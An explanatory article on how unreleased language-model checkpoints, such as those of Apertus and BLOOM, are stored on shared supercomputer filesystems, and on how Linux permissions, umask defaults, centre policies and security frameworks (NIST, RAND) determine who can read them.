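# Who can read unreleased model checkpoints on shared supercomputer filesystems

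## How checkpoints come to lie on a shared filesystem

A supercomputer is a set of hundreds or thousands of separate computers, called nodes, that share a fast network and usually one large pool of storage. Governments and universities pay for many of these machines and open them to researchers from every field, so a climate group, a chemistry group and a group training a language model may all use the same machine at once. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. During training, the group repeatedly saves the weights to the shared storage, and each save is called a checkpoint. Until the group publishes the model, which some groups never do, its checkpoints are unreleased weights on disks that thousands of unrelated people also use.

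Which of those people can read the files depends on file permissions, user groups, backups and the powers of administrators. Engineers built most of these mechanisms long before anyone trained a language model on a supercomputer.

The main example here is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) trained on Alps, the centre's main machine. They released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 and 70 billion weights. BLOOM, an older model, is more useful for file sizes because its makers published them. BigScience, an open collaboration of researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a supercomputer of the French state. So much about both teams' storage is public because they meant to give their models away from the start. A team that wanted to keep its model secret might have arranged its directories differently.

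### What a checkpoint contains

Training repeats one step many times. The model predicts some text, the training program measures the error, and a component called the optimizer changes every weight slightly to make the error smaller. The optimizer works partly from the history of earlier steps, so it keeps a few extra numbers for each weight, called the optimizer state. Without the optimizer state, a run cannot simply resume where it stopped, but someone who only wants to use the model does not need it.

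BLOOM has 176.247 billion weights, and in Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* the model-hosting company that led the engineering set out what each full checkpoint held. Per weight it comes to:

- 2 bytes for the working copy of the weight, in a short number format called bf16;
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the same weight, which the optimizer updates;
- 8 bytes of optimizer state, that is, two running averages of 4 bytes each.

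(The last line is an inference from the choice of optimizer. BLOOM's was Adam, which keeps two averages per weight.)

The working copy alone therefore takes $176.247 \times 10^9 \times 2 \approx 352 \times 10^9$ bytes. In binary units, where a gigabyte is $2^{30}$ bytes, that is about 328 GB, and Hugging Face gives 329. All 14 bytes per weight come to about 2,298 binary gigabytes, which matches the stated 2.3 TB if one divides by 1,000 instead of the 1,024 gigabytes in a binary terabyte. BigScience (2022) gave the same two sizes on its public progress page while the run was still going. In the forum thread *How much disk does each of the bloom models require?* (2022), a BigScience member gave a rule of thumb of 2 times the number of weights for running a model and 13 times for training one, which is close to the 14 used here.

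Six sevenths of a full checkpoint is thus material that a person who only wants to run the model can leave behind.

A checkpoint of this size is also split across many files, because no single processor holds the whole model during training. One copy of BLOOM took up 48 GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic), and the run used 384. Each process writes out the slice it holds. *Storage*, a chapter of an engineering handbook, records a 2.3 TB checkpoint on Jean Zay that 384 processes saved in parallel in 40 seconds, or about 6 GB each. The files sit in a directory, and the access rights on the directory and on each file all affect who can read the model.

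### Why a long run keeps writing them

*BLOOM* (BigScience Workshop, 2024) reports one or two GPU failures a week over three and a half months of training. The 384 GPUs ran in sync, so one failure could stop all of them and erase whatever the model had learned since the last save. The team saved every three hours and kept spare nodes ready, so the failures set training back only a little.

Apertus ran on up to 4,096 GPUs, and with more parts there are more failures. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put the expected time between failures at a few hours and the cost of a save at a few seconds. They chose the interval with the Young/Daly formula, a standard result which balances the time a run spends on saving against the time it spends redoing lost work. If one save costs $C$ and failures come on average every $M$, the best interval is roughly

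$$T \approx \sqrt{2CM}.$$

For example, if $C$ is ten seconds and $M$ is five hours, this gives an interval of ten minutes. The team settled on a checkpoint every 250 iterations (training steps), which take about 24 minutes at the throughput they measured on the full 4,096 GPUs. They presumably used a somewhat larger $C$ or $M$ than in this example.

Training on a public supercomputer would require checkpoints even if the machine never failed, because a project does not get its nodes for three months at a stretch. Users submit jobs to a queue, and each job has a time limit. For Apertus, CSCS raised the limit to 48 hours, and the team chained the jobs. Each job submitted its successor, received a signal a few minutes before its time ran out, wrote a last checkpoint and stopped. The next job might start on different nodes, so checkpoints go to shared storage, where that job can read them from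 any node it is assigned, and not to a disk inside the node that made them.

Teams sometimes need a checkpoint older than the latest one. The Apertus team switched to a faster, coarser number format, trained on about 300 billion tokens (word fragments), saw the error jump and went back to the point before the switch. At the 70-billion model's later batch size, that is nearly 18,000 steps, or some 70 checkpoints. A team that had kept only its two or three newest saves would have had to repeat far more of the run. Researchers who study how a model learns also want older checkpoints. The number a team keeps is limited mainly by disk space. BLOOM's training run saved a checkpoint every three hours, or around 850 in total. At 2.3 TB each, keeping them all would have taken about 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes). The BigScience Workshop listed disk-space problems among the causes of its few outages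 of five to ten hours.

### How Lustre and GPFS are built

No single disk or server could take in 2.3 TB in 40 seconds, so supercomputers use parallel filesystems, which spread every large file over many servers and let many nodes read and write at once. Alps uses Lustre, which is open-source software. Jean Zay uses GPFS, which IBM now sells as Storage Scale.

Lustre uses two kinds of server. Metadata servers store the directory tree, with each file's name, size, owner and permissions. Data servers store the files' contents, split into pieces. CSCS's *Alps Storage* lists 6 metadata servers, 80 data servers and 8,480 hard disks for Capstor, the largest filesystem on Alps.

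Any machine that mounts the filesystem is a client, including the login nodes where people type commands, the compute nodes where jobs run, and the nodes that move data in and out of the centre. To read a file, a client sends the file's path to a metadata server. If permissions allow the access, the server replies with the locations of the file's pieces on the data servers, and the client fetches them directly. The filesystem thus stores a file's name and access rights separately from its contents, a separation that comes up again with backups and encryption.

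GPFS storage servers offer blocks of disk over the network. Some blocks hold directories and access rights, and others hold file contents. The GPFS software on the client reads both kinds, and locks stop two clients from changing the same block at once. Because GPFS has no special class of server that must handle every request to open a file, the client does more of the work, and more depends on who controls it.

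A shared filesystem has one directory tree, and a path points to the same file or directory on every node that mounts it. The BigScience Workshop described the storage used for BLOOM as a GPFS filesystem "shared between all nodes and users of the supercomputer". On Alps, each user's scratch directory is `/capstor/scratch/cscs/` followed by the username. Another user can try to open that path from any node that mounts the filesystem, and the access rights determine whether the attempt succeeds.

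Alps adds a layer that could give a different impression. CSCS divides the machine by software into several platforms, one for weather and climate, one for machine learning and so on, and moves nodes between them as demand changes. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, call these platforms logically isolated. The isolation covers nodes and software settings. It did not give the training run a filesystem to itself: when the speed of the early runs swung up and down for no visible reason, the engineers traced most of what remained unexplained to unrelated jobs that were using the same storage. Those jobs' owners were, in the most literal way, on the same disks as Apertus. (Slowing a neighbour down requires no right to read the neighbour's files, so this is evidence of sharing and nothing more.)

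Containers also do little to separate users' files. A container is a packaged software environment that a job carries with it, and a program inside one sees only the directories listed in the container's settings file. But in a tutorial on training language models, CSCS has the user list `/capstor` and `/iopsstor`, the whole of the two big filesystems. This is convenient, and it leaves only the files' access rights to keep users out of each other's data.

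### Users, groups and root

The access rights apply to accounts. A user is one account, which the system identifies by a number and which usually belongs to one person. Every file has exactly one owner, initially the user whose program created it.

A group is a list of users, and every file also belongs to one group. Centres commonly create a group for each project so that its members can share files. CSCS's *File Systems* gives the example of a user, bobsmith, who belongs to three groups: `g152`, `g174` and `vasp6`.

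Root, the administrator's account, is not subject to ordinary permission checks. The storage servers may or may not grant root on a client the same exemption, depending on how the centre has configured them.

### Home, project, scratch and archive space

A centre usually has one or a few parallel filesystems, divided into several kinds of space with different rules. The kinds are fairly constant across centres, but their names differ, which causes much confusion.

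Checkpoints don't end up in users' home directories because the space is too small. CSCS gives each user 50 GB, which would not hold even the working copy of Apertus's larger model. The centre mounts home directories on every cluster and keeps them on a separate system from the big Lustre filesystems.

Running jobs write to scratch space, which is large and fast. The centre usually doesn't back it up, and it automatically deletes files that nobody has used for some weeks. On Alps, each user's scratch directory holds 150 TB by default. At CINES, a French national computing centre, a whole project group shares 20 TB by default, which is enough for eight full BLOOM checkpoints.

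Project space lasts longer and belongs to a project as a whole. At CSCS, where it is called Store, each project has a directory named after its group. Every member can read and write there, and the centre copies the files to tape. Store is on Capstor and uses the same 80 data servers as scratch, but CSCS reserves two of the six metadata servers for it. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *File Systems* describes the same arrangement on GPFS. A group called `bsc01`, for example, has the directory `/gpfs/projects/bsc01`, and the centre asks people to run jobs from there or from the group's scratch directory rather than from home. On Lucia, a Belgian machine that also runs GPFS, Cenaero applies the limits on both project and scratch space to the project's group.

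Users on all these machines normally belong to several groups at once, as bobsmith does, so everyone currently in a project's group can read its directory. These authorized readers may include a student who joined for another part of the project, or a collaborator from another university who has since left the project.

Archive space is for files that people want to keep but seldom open. CINES calls its archive Store, a name CSCS uses for something else. The CINES system moves files between disk and magnetic tape automatically, so a user who opens an old file may have to wait for it to come back from tape. When a team finishes a run and wants to keep its old checkpoints, it will typically move them from scratch to project space or an archive before the cleaning process deletes them. There may then be two copies, each with its own access rules.

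### Where the Apertus checkpoints went

Coles and colleagues sorted the run's files by how the program used them. They put the training text, 63 TB in some 2,800 large files, on solid-state drives because thousands of processes read it in small pieces. They put checkpoints on the high-capacity hard-disk tier because hard disks handle long, continuous writes well enough. The writes were asynchronous, so training continued during them, but the engineers could still measure a small slowdown each time.

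That passage does not name the hard-disk tier, but of the storage systems that CSCS lists for Alps, only Capstor runs on hard disks at that scale, so the checkpoints were almost certainly stored there. All Alps users have a scratch directory on Capstor. According to CSCS's current guide, the standard shortcut to scratch space on the machine-learning clusters leads to the solid-state system, which suggests that someone deliberately set the checkpoints to go to hard disk.

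The number of checkpoints that stayed there is harder to establish. The 70-billion-parameter model trained for 1.1 million steps, so at one save every 250 steps the run wrote about 4,400 checkpoints. Hernández-Cano and colleagues give that interval in their account of checkpointing, but not how many checkpoints they kept. The team offers intermediate checkpoints for download on the model's public card, Swiss AI's *Apertus 70B 2509*, but doesn't say how many there are.

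Apertus used the AdEMAMix optimizer, which keeps one more running average per weight than Adam. If the team saved everything at the same precision as BigScience, a full checkpoint took 18 bytes per weight instead of 14, or about 1.26 TB, and all 4,400 checkpoints would have filled about 5.5 petabytes. That is a small part of Capstor, whose disks hold 129 petabytes before redundancy, but far more than one user's default of 150 TB, which would hold about 119 checkpoints. The team must have had a special allocation or deleted most checkpoints as it went along, and quite possibly both.

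After the main run, teams train the finished base model further to follow instructions or reason better, and each stage produces another set of weights that somebody could copy and run. For the successor, Apertus v1.5, Swiss AI lists separate 70-billion models for the base and two later stages, in addition to the one with the plain name. The later-stage models are often more useful than the base model. They are also small by the standards of a training run because a finished model needs no optimizer state. At 2 bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 GB.

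None of this establishes who could read the Apertus checkpoints before September 2025. Coles and colleagues describe the storage tier, the checkpoint interval and how the run wrote its checkpoints, but not the owner, group or permissions of the directories. CSCS's storage guides explain how the centre lays out space for all its users, but don't discuss any particular model's directories. The published descriptions fit equally well whether only a handful of engineers could open the files or every account on Alps could.

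## Three views on keeping unreleased weights there

How much this uncertainty matters depends on who a team expects might try to read its weights. A curious fellow user calls for far less protection than a foreign intelligence service. Opinion falls roughly into three views, which are that ordinary permissions are enough, that the computing centre should enforce separation, and that weights should be kept only on dedicated systems. Most people who hold these views have written about research data in general or about AI companies rather than checkpoints on academic machines, so applying their arguments here takes some inference.

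### Ordinary permissions suffice

People who think project groups are enough protection rarely defend that view in papers, so their case has to be inferred from how they run their machines. The storage guides of CSCS and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, for example, explain where to put shared files but don't argue that the arrangement is safe.

It starts from the fact that weights are files, and that shared machines already hold other files worth protecting. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, list sensitive research data, personal information and intellectual property among the things that supercomputers store. If project groups can keep those apart, they can keep a checkpoint apart too. (The comparison only goes so far. For patient records and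 the like, the same authors note that a centre may have to meet special security standards.)

Sharing files is also one reason people use these machines. When the Apertus team prepared data for the later stages of training, it needed volunteers to label examples by hand. Coles and colleagues describe a web application that let the volunteers work directly on the datasets while others tested classifiers and trained models on the same files, so nobody had to copy the data elsewhere. Isolating users from one another would have slowed this work and might well have produced extra copies, each with permissions that could be set incorrectly.

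A shared machine is also the only kind most public teams can get. Coles and colleagues note that the cost of training large models has mostly confined the work to private companies. The largest Apertus run used over 6 million GPU hours, and CSCS lent the project extra nodes from the common pool as release deadlines approached. If the rules had required a separate machine, Apertus probably would not have been trained.

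Finally, many of these teams publish their weights anyway. Someone who copied the Apertus weights in the summer of 2025 would have had them only a few weeks or months before everyone could download them in September. It's hard to justify spending much on security to prevent that. But this argument only holds if the team does publish. A team that planned to release its model, then tested it and decided it was too dangerous, would have been storing the weights with security chosen on the assumption that they would become public.

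### Centre-enforced separation

*HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024) draws on more than two decades of experience with shared machines at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre funded by the US Department of Defense. Its premise is that everyone who uses a supercomputer for high-performance computing (HPC) is a software developer, though most work in other fields. A physicist who writes a simulation, for example, wants a plot for a paper. The first version of the program will have bugs, and the physicist won't have thought about security.

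One of the two ways to deal with this is to improve the software and train the people who write it. Prout and colleagues think this is hopeless because there is far too much software to fix, some of it is proprietary, and someone still has to run the first, buggy version somewhere. Users would also have to care enough about security to use the tools the centre gave them, and at a university new students arrive every autumn. In slides for a talk with the same title, Prout (2024) argues that "if everyone is responsible for something, no one is," and reports that the laboratory once offered users cryptographic tools to protect their programs' network traffic, but very few adopted them.

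The other way is to change the machine so that users' mistakes can't do much harm. On most computers, a file's owner decides who else may read it, but Lincoln Laboratory limits that choice. Its users can share files only through a project group the laboratory has approved. Each group has a data steward, usually the project's leader, who decides who joins and leaves. The laboratory modified the operating system to enforce the limit, so an ordinary user cannot make a file readable by everyone on the machine, even on purpose.

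Prout and colleagues had research data in mind, but their argument also applies well to training runs. Suppose a collaborator can't open a checkpoint the evening before a deadline. A tired student makes the whole directory readable by everyone, and neither of them remembers to change it back. Because the run continues normally, nobody has a reason to check the permissions again. Under ordinary permissions, the directory may stay open for months. On Lincoln Laboratory's machines, the student's command would not have opened the directory to everyone.

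The Apertus project shows how well-meaning users can cause trouble for everyone else, though the problem involved the network and not the filesystem. Project members used CSCS's connection to fetch files from a very large number of websites to check whether the owners had opted out of AI training. According to Coles and colleagues, the traffic looked like an attack to outside internet providers, and a block on the centre's addresses would have cut off other scientists' work as well. The centre responded with new procedures and monitoring. This response is close to Prout's reasoning, although the centre's purpose is open science.

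Prout and colleagues concede that some users will find approved groups bureaucratic, but reply that the paperwork teaches people about licences and legal duties that many have never had to consider. They also say that many of the measures don't slow the system, and that the sponsors of users' work trust it more because a mistyped command can no longer expose their data to every user. They don't provide a count of leaks before and after. They base their claim that accidental leakage is now much less likely on how the controls work, which is decent evidence for the claim but gives little indication of how common such leaks were.

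### What NIST asks of shared storage

NIST has published two documents on the security of supercomputers, and both lean towards having the centre enforce separation. This support is not quite independent, because Prout and Reuther helped write both.

Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues call the 2024 document a conceptual guide, not a checklist. They say that file permissions and the operating systems that enforce them are often the only boundary between users. Even so, they ask fairly little of centres. They recommend giving only authorised users access to files and directories, and not letting machines outside the centre's security boundary mount the filesystem, since whoever controls such a machine may control all the data on it. Their most demanding advice is to encrypt data separately for each user or group, which is "highly recommended when possible". They also warn that a file's name,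 size and date can reveal information even to people who can't open it. For example, a directory of files called `checkpoint`, with 70B in the path, could reveal a model's existence and size.

The second document is an overlay, a set of adjustments to NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) drafted *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* for public comment, and NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* page dates the final version to 4 May 2026. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline, the middle one of NIST's three standard sets of controls, and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers. In the abstract of the final version, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) list protecting AI models first among the reasons to secure these machines.

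For storage, the 2025 draft asked centres to do the following:

- let only administrators log in to the storage servers, while users reach their files through the mounted filesystem;
- keep users' own programs on the login and compute nodes, away from the storage servers;
- give administrators separate ordinary accounts, so that they don't run everyday jobs as root;
- keep the most detailed logs on the management servers, then on the login nodes, with a lower priority for storage and compute nodes;
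- back up configuration and critical project data first.

Most of this protects the storage servers from the users. Protection of one user's files from another user comes mainly from the general baseline, which includes the principle that people should have only the access they need. Because storage logs are given low priority, a centre that followed the advice might have little record of who had read an unreleased checkpoint. Most academic machines on which people train language models have several unrelated tenants, and according to the draft, such machines may need their own overlay, built on the one it proposes.

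### Dedicated systems only

The most demanding view comes from research on AI companies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US research organisation RAND, examines what it would take to prevent the theft of a leading model's weights. The weights are the product of all the money, data and computing that went into the model, so a thief gets what RAND calls the "crown jewels" without paying for any of it.

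In the report, Nevo and colleagues found 38 distinct ways to get at weights, according to the summary *Securing AI Model Weights* from Irregular, the security company that co-author Dan Lahav runs. They sorted attackers by capability, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and estimated how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker.

From this they derived five security levels, SL1 to SL5, with preliminary benchmarks. Each level describes the attackers a system should be able to withstand. According to Lisa Thiergart's talk *Security*, a system at SL1 can fend off amateurs, one at SL3 should withstand organised cybercrime and insiders (people who already have some legitimate access), and one at SL5 should hold out against a state that has made it a priority target. Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3,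 with perhaps a few doing some of the work for SL4. The talk is undated and she stressed that companies don't publish this information, so her guess is useful mainly as a sign of how hard the upper levels are to reach.

None of these sources states that academic supercomputers are unfit for unreleased weights, but that conclusion is only a short inference from them. A company can choose whom to employ and which employees can access the weights, while a public supercomputing centre exists to give accounts to outsiders. Prout and colleagues point out that these users often come from several organisations with different rules. An attacker who obtains an account, by stealing a password or applying for computing time, starts out inside the machine. RAND's levels put insiders at SL3, so a centre with thousands of accounts faces something like an SL3 threat even without counting state attackers.

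The same reasoning favors fewer copies and fewer people with access, since each copy has to be guarded and an intelligence service could bribe, threaten or deceive anyone who can reach one. A team that took this seriously would want a handful of copies on dedicated machines, accessible to only a few people. A long training run on shared storage tends instead to leave thousands of checkpoints open to a project group in which many members never need the weights.

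Work that builds on the RAND levels has mostly focused on companies. According to multipliercg's newsletter post *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a group called the SL5 Task Force is trying to turn SL5 into a standard that AI companies could adopt, and the Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure clusters. The nearest equivalent for public machines is the NIST overlay, which is designed for a much lower level of security. A centre that met every control in a moderate baseline would be well run, but it probably couldn't resist a state that had made it a top target.

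Someone who believes in dedicated systems can accept how the Apertus team worked. The case for dedicated systems applies to weights that a capable state would go to some trouble to steal, and a state has little reason to steal a model whose makers have promised to give it away. To that extent, "ordinary permissions suffice" and "dedicated systems only" can both be right, about different models. But a team chooses its storage before training, when it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be.

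### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about **how often permissions fail**. Small individual risks add up across a group. Suppose that 50 people can change the permissions on a project's checkpoints, and that each has a 2% chance of leaving one open to everyone at some point during the run. (Both numbers are invented.) If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it happens at least once is

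$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

With five people it falls to about 10%. A defender of ordinary permissions can answer that an open file does no harm until an outsider looks for it, and that the climate scientists sharing the system are busy with their own work. That is a fair answer about climate scientists, but it doesn't address someone who opened an account in order to look.

The three views split differently on **whether anyone can exclude root**. Ordinary permissions and Lincoln Laboratory's stricter ones both let administrators read anything, and both views accept this because users of a shared machine have to trust whoever runs it. But an intruder may gain the same powers. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues warn that root on a single compute node may give root on every system in the machine, depending on how the centre has configured it, and that centres can't effectively separate administrative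 control of the storage from that of the machine it serves. They also say that encryption with a separate key for each user or group would keep out even an administrator. If that works during a training run, one of the best arguments for dedicated systems no longer holds. HPCwire (2023) reported a more modest measure at MIT, which had replaced administrators' direct root access with `sudo`, a command that grants root's powers and records their use, so administrators there can still read a checkpoint but leave a record when they do.

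The views also rest on different assumptions about **how long copies survive**. If scratch space is purged automatically, a brief mistake with permissions exposes a file for a few weeks at most. But people keep results, and centres encourage them to. The 2025 draft of the NIST overlay recommends that centres train users to copy their output promptly to external archives, which suits climate simulations better than secret weights. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues say that data stays in long-term project storage for years and in archives for decades, by which time the person who set the permissions may have changed jobs.

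The last question is **what a stolen checkpoint is worth**, and the sources seem to be considering different objects. RAND's team was considering the finished weights of a leading company's model. The draft overlay, in explaining why centres needn't back everything up, describes intermediate results as changing often and having "little innate value". A checkpoint from the middle of a run is an intermediate result in the ordinary sense, and its own team may delete it within a day. The last checkpoint of the same run looks the same on disk but holds the result of the run's millions of GPU hours.

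## How permission bits and project groups decide who can read a file

Linux checks access to a temporary checkpoint the same way it checks access to the finished model. The result depends on the user's account and groups, and on the permission bits of the file and the directories above it. For a checkpoint, those bits are often defaults that nobody on the team chose.

### The check, step by step

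Every file and directory has nine permission bits. The owner, the file's group and everyone else each have a set of three, for read, write and execute. A directory listing shows them as letters. If a file is marked `rw-r-----`, the owner can read and change it, the group can read it, and nobody else can open it. Administrators usually write this as a number, adding up 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute in each set, so `rw-r-----` is 640 (or equivalently 0640).

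On a directory, the read bit lets someone list the names of the files inside, and the write bit lets them create and remove files. The execute bit, also called search permission, lets them pass through the directory to reach something inside it.

Suppose a program tries to open `/scratch/anna/run1/weights.pt`. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* explains that the system works through the path from left to right. It looks up `scratch` in the top directory, `anna` in `scratch`, `run1` in `anna`, and finally `weights.pt` in `run1`. The program needs search permission on each of these directories. If it lacks that permission on any of them, the attempt fails with "Permission denied" before the system checks the file's own permissions. A symbolic link (a small file that points to another path) doesn't bypass these checks, because the system resolves the other path under the same rules.

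If the program gets as far as the file, Linux picks exactly one of the three sets of bits:

- If the account owns the file, the owner's bits apply.
- If it doesn't, but the file's group is one of the program's groups, the group's bits apply.
- In all other cases, the bits for everyone else apply.

If the chosen set of permission bits doesn't grant access, Linux doesn't try the next set. If a file has permissions 604, for example, its owner can read it, other members of its group can't, and everyone else on the machine can.

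A user who belongs to several groups, such as bobsmith in CSCS's example, has the group permissions on any file that belongs to one of those groups. Root normally bypasses all these checks.

### One checkpoint and three people

Anna runs the training job, and the file `weights.pt` belongs to her and to the project group, `lm70`. Ben is in that group. Clara is a chemist with an account on the same machine but no connection to the project. The file has permissions 644, which let everyone read it, and the directory `run1` has 755, which lets everyone list it and pass through it. Everyone can also pass through `/scratch`. Access to the file therefore depends on the permissions of Anna's own scratch directory, `/scratch/anna`, which also belongs to `lm70`.

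| Permissions on `/scratch/anna` | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 755 | can read the file | can read the file | can read the file |
| 711 | can read the file | can read it if he knows the name `run1` | can read it if she knows the name `run1` |
| 750 | can read the file | can read the file | gets no further than `/scratch/anna` |
| 700 | can read the file | gets no further than `/scratch/anna` | gets no further than `/scratch/anna` |

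With the directory set to 750, Clara can't open the weights even though the file itself grants read access to everyone. This change also protects everything else below the directory, including the checkpoints that the job will write next week. *File Permission Advice*, from the University of California, Riverside's computing centre (UCR HPCC), recommends it as the measure that gives the most benefit for the least effort.

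But the file still has its loose permissions, which take effect if somebody moves it to a more open directory. *ARC System Changes* (2025), a notice from Virginia Tech's computing centre, ARC, points out that the usual command for moving files keeps their old group and permissions. If Anna tidies up by moving `weights.pt` to a directory that everyone can enter, Clara can read it, although nobody has changed its permissions. A team can prevent this by restricting access to the files as well as the directory.

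With 711, outsiders can pass through a directory but can't list it. Some centres suggest compromises like this for sharing. For web files, UCR HPCC offers 701, which treats outsiders the same way but gives the group no access. Under either mode, outsiders who know a file's name can read it if the file's own permissions allow it. This protects checkpoints only weakly, because training programs name files by a fixed rule, which makes the names easier to guess, and outsiders can learn directory names too. On LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, every user can see the directory from which anyone's batch job started and the command that submitted it, with all its arguments. The centre advises people to be careful when naming jobs and directories.

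### How the umask sets permissions on new files

When a program creates a file, it asks for certain permissions, typically 0666 for a file (read and write for everyone) and 0777 for a directory. The umask, a setting of the session in which the program runs, then removes some of them. NERSC's *Unix File Permissions*, a guide from a large US computing centre, gives the rule as a bitwise operation:

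$$\text{permissions} = \text{requested} \ \text{AND} \ \text{NOT}\,(\text{umask}).$$

Every bit that is 1 in the umask becomes 0 in the result, and the other bits stay as the program requested them. For a file under umask 0027:

```
requested 0666    110 110 110
umask     0027    000 010 111
result    0640    110 100 000
```

It's tempting to subtract the digits instead. That happens to work for a file under 0022, but under 0027 the last digit would come out as minus one. The common values give:

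| Umask | New file | New directory | Who can read the file, if the directories allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0002 | 0664 | 0775 | everyone (the group can also write) |
| 0022 | 0644 | 0755 | everyone |
| 0027 | 0640 | 0750 | owner and group |
| 0007 | 0660 | 0770 | owner and group (the group can also write) |
| 0077 | 0600 | 0700 | owner only |

Even cluster administrators can get umask values wrong. In the University of Geneva forum thread *Some directory permission seem to change on their own*, an administrator tells users who want to share files that umask 0002 will give new files mode 660 and new directories 770. Umask 0002 actually gives 664 and 775, while the modes he or she describes come from 0007. A user who followed the advice would have let everyone on the machine read the files, unless a directory further up was closed to them.

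The umask applies only when a program creates a file, so changing it doesn't affect existing files. Members of a team can also have different umasks, because each program inherits its umask from the session that started it. If two people take turns submitting the jobs of a long run, the run's checkpoints may have two owners and two sets of permissions. Programs can also override the umask, including programs ordinarily used to move checkpoints. *Who can access my files?*, from Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC), gives the examples of unpacking an archive and copying with `rsync -a`, which keeps the permissions of the original.

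### What training software does

A training program could avoid much of this by requesting tighter permissions for its files. PyTorch, the library that most language-model training builds on, generally doesn't. According to the *torch.save* documentation, its basic saving function takes the object to save, a filename and some file-format options, but has no option for permissions. Programmers can control the permissions by opening the file themselves and passing it to the function instead of a filename, but they have to think of doing this.

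Large runs use a different part of the library, in which each process writes its own slice of the model. In the source code of version 2.7, PyTorch creates the checkpoint's directory and any missing directories above it, then opens each file for writing, all without specifying permissions. OpenStack's *Apply Restrictive File Permissions*, a security guide for programmers, includes a Python program that writes "secrets!" to a file without specifying permissions, and every user can read the file under that system's umask. The guide recommends restricting such a file to its owner. With PyTorch's writer, a umask of 0022 produces directories and files that everyone can read, unless the team has restricted access to a directory above them.

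Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training very large models, bases its checkpoint writer on PyTorch's, according to NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.filesystem_async*. The options NVIDIA adds don't concern permissions either, so its checkpoints presumably follow the umask too.

Some programs do produce private files, apparently by accident. A common precaution is to write a file under a temporary name and rename it only once it is complete, so that a crash can't leave half a checkpoint under the real name. One of the standard functions for making temporary files creates them, as the documentation of Python puts it, "readable and writable only by the creating user ID", and the restriction survives the renaming. (PyTorch's distributed writer also renames one of its files, the index to the checkpoint, but creates it in the ordinary way, so the umask applies.)

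This probably explains a complaint from March 2021 about Ignite, a library that adds training tools to PyTorch. In the exchange, preserved as Lightrun's *Checkpoint handler save files with wrong permissions* (2021), a user reported that plain PyTorch saved a medical-imaging model as `rw-r--r--`, readable by everyone, while Ignite saved a similar one as `rw-------`. The user called it an urgent bug because a release was close. An Ignite developer suggested temporarily switching off the safer way of saving and promised a fix.

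Hugging Face's download library behaved the same way. In Lightrun's copy of the bug report *Permission on local cached files should be configurable*, a user complained that only the person who downloaded a model could read its files, because the library first fetched them into a temporary file. Each colleague therefore had to download a separate copy. The user proposed that the library apply the umask instead.

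In both bug reports, the users wanted their files to be more open. Two reports are not many, but the imbalance makes sense because a colleague who can't open a file notices at once and complains, while a file that strangers can open causes no error.

### What the centres set by default

The software relies on the umask to set permissions, so the centre's default matters a great deal. On the Belgian machine Lucia the default is 0002, according to Cenaero's *Umask*, so anyone who can reach a new file can read it. Cenaero says this is the default of RHEL 8, a widely used version of Linux, while UCR HPCC says that most Linux systems use the equivalent of 0022. Both values let users outside the group read a new file, so a centre that leaves the setting alone will probably get files that everyone can read. Cenaero calls its default quite permissive, but the danger it describes is that members of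 the same group could change or delete each other's files.

Whether someone can read a file depends on the permissions of the directories that contain it, as well as on the umask. NSC uses the same 002 umask as Lucia, but creates home directories and each user's personal area with permissions 0700. Other ordinary users can't read files while they are in those directories, even if the files' own permissions would allow it. Boston University's default is 022, but the centre closes each project's space to other projects unless the lead investigator asks to open it. The umask page for Lucia doesn't cover directory permissions, so it isn't enough to establish whether Clara could read a checkpoint there.

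Other centres use a default umask to remove access to the files themselves for users outside the file's group. On Jean Zay, where BigScience trained BLOOM, the default is 0027, according to the *Miscellaneous* page of the machine's user-maintained documentation. If that was already the default in 2022, other projects could not read new BLOOM checkpoints unless someone on the team loosened the permissions or the saving program overrode the umask. Oakland University's *Changing Default Permissions*, from Michigan, gives the same default for home, scratch and project space, and NERSC sets 007.

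Several centres have recently changed from open to closed:

- Virginia Tech went from 022 to 007 in August 2025.
- Riverside removed access for everyone outside the group on 19 February 2026, in effect going from 022 to 027.
- The University of Illinois's supercomputing centre went from 022 to 077 on its Hydro cluster, as NCSA's *File and Directory Access Control List (ACL)* describes.

NCSA wanted to stop users from accidentally granting overly broad access, which suggests that its administrators had seen it happen, though the centre gives no count. Virginia Tech ARC made the change mainly so that project members could edit each other's files, and mentions less accidental exposure of private data as a further benefit. A umask of 007 serves both purposes because it gives the group write access and everyone else no access, so project members can work together without opening their files to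 every user on the machine.

A new default doesn't change existing files. Virginia Tech ARC tells users that these keep their old permissions until somebody changes them by hand. A training run at Riverside that started in January 2026 and finished in March could have left one directory containing some checkpoints that everyone may read and others that only the group may read. Both universities also explain how to restore the old behaviour with one line in a settings file, which is useful for people who share data widely but means that the centre's default doesn't guarantee how any particular user's files are set.

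On some machines, the strongest protection comes from the project's top directory. CSC, Finland's national computing centre, creates project and scratch directories with full access for the project group and none for anyone else, according to its *How do the project and scratch file permissions work?* An administrator's account owns each directory, so ordinary project members can't change its permission bits to open it to the whole machine. On LUMI, too, every member of a project can see its directories by default. CSC warns that giving access to "others" may, depending on where the file is, let in every user of the machine.

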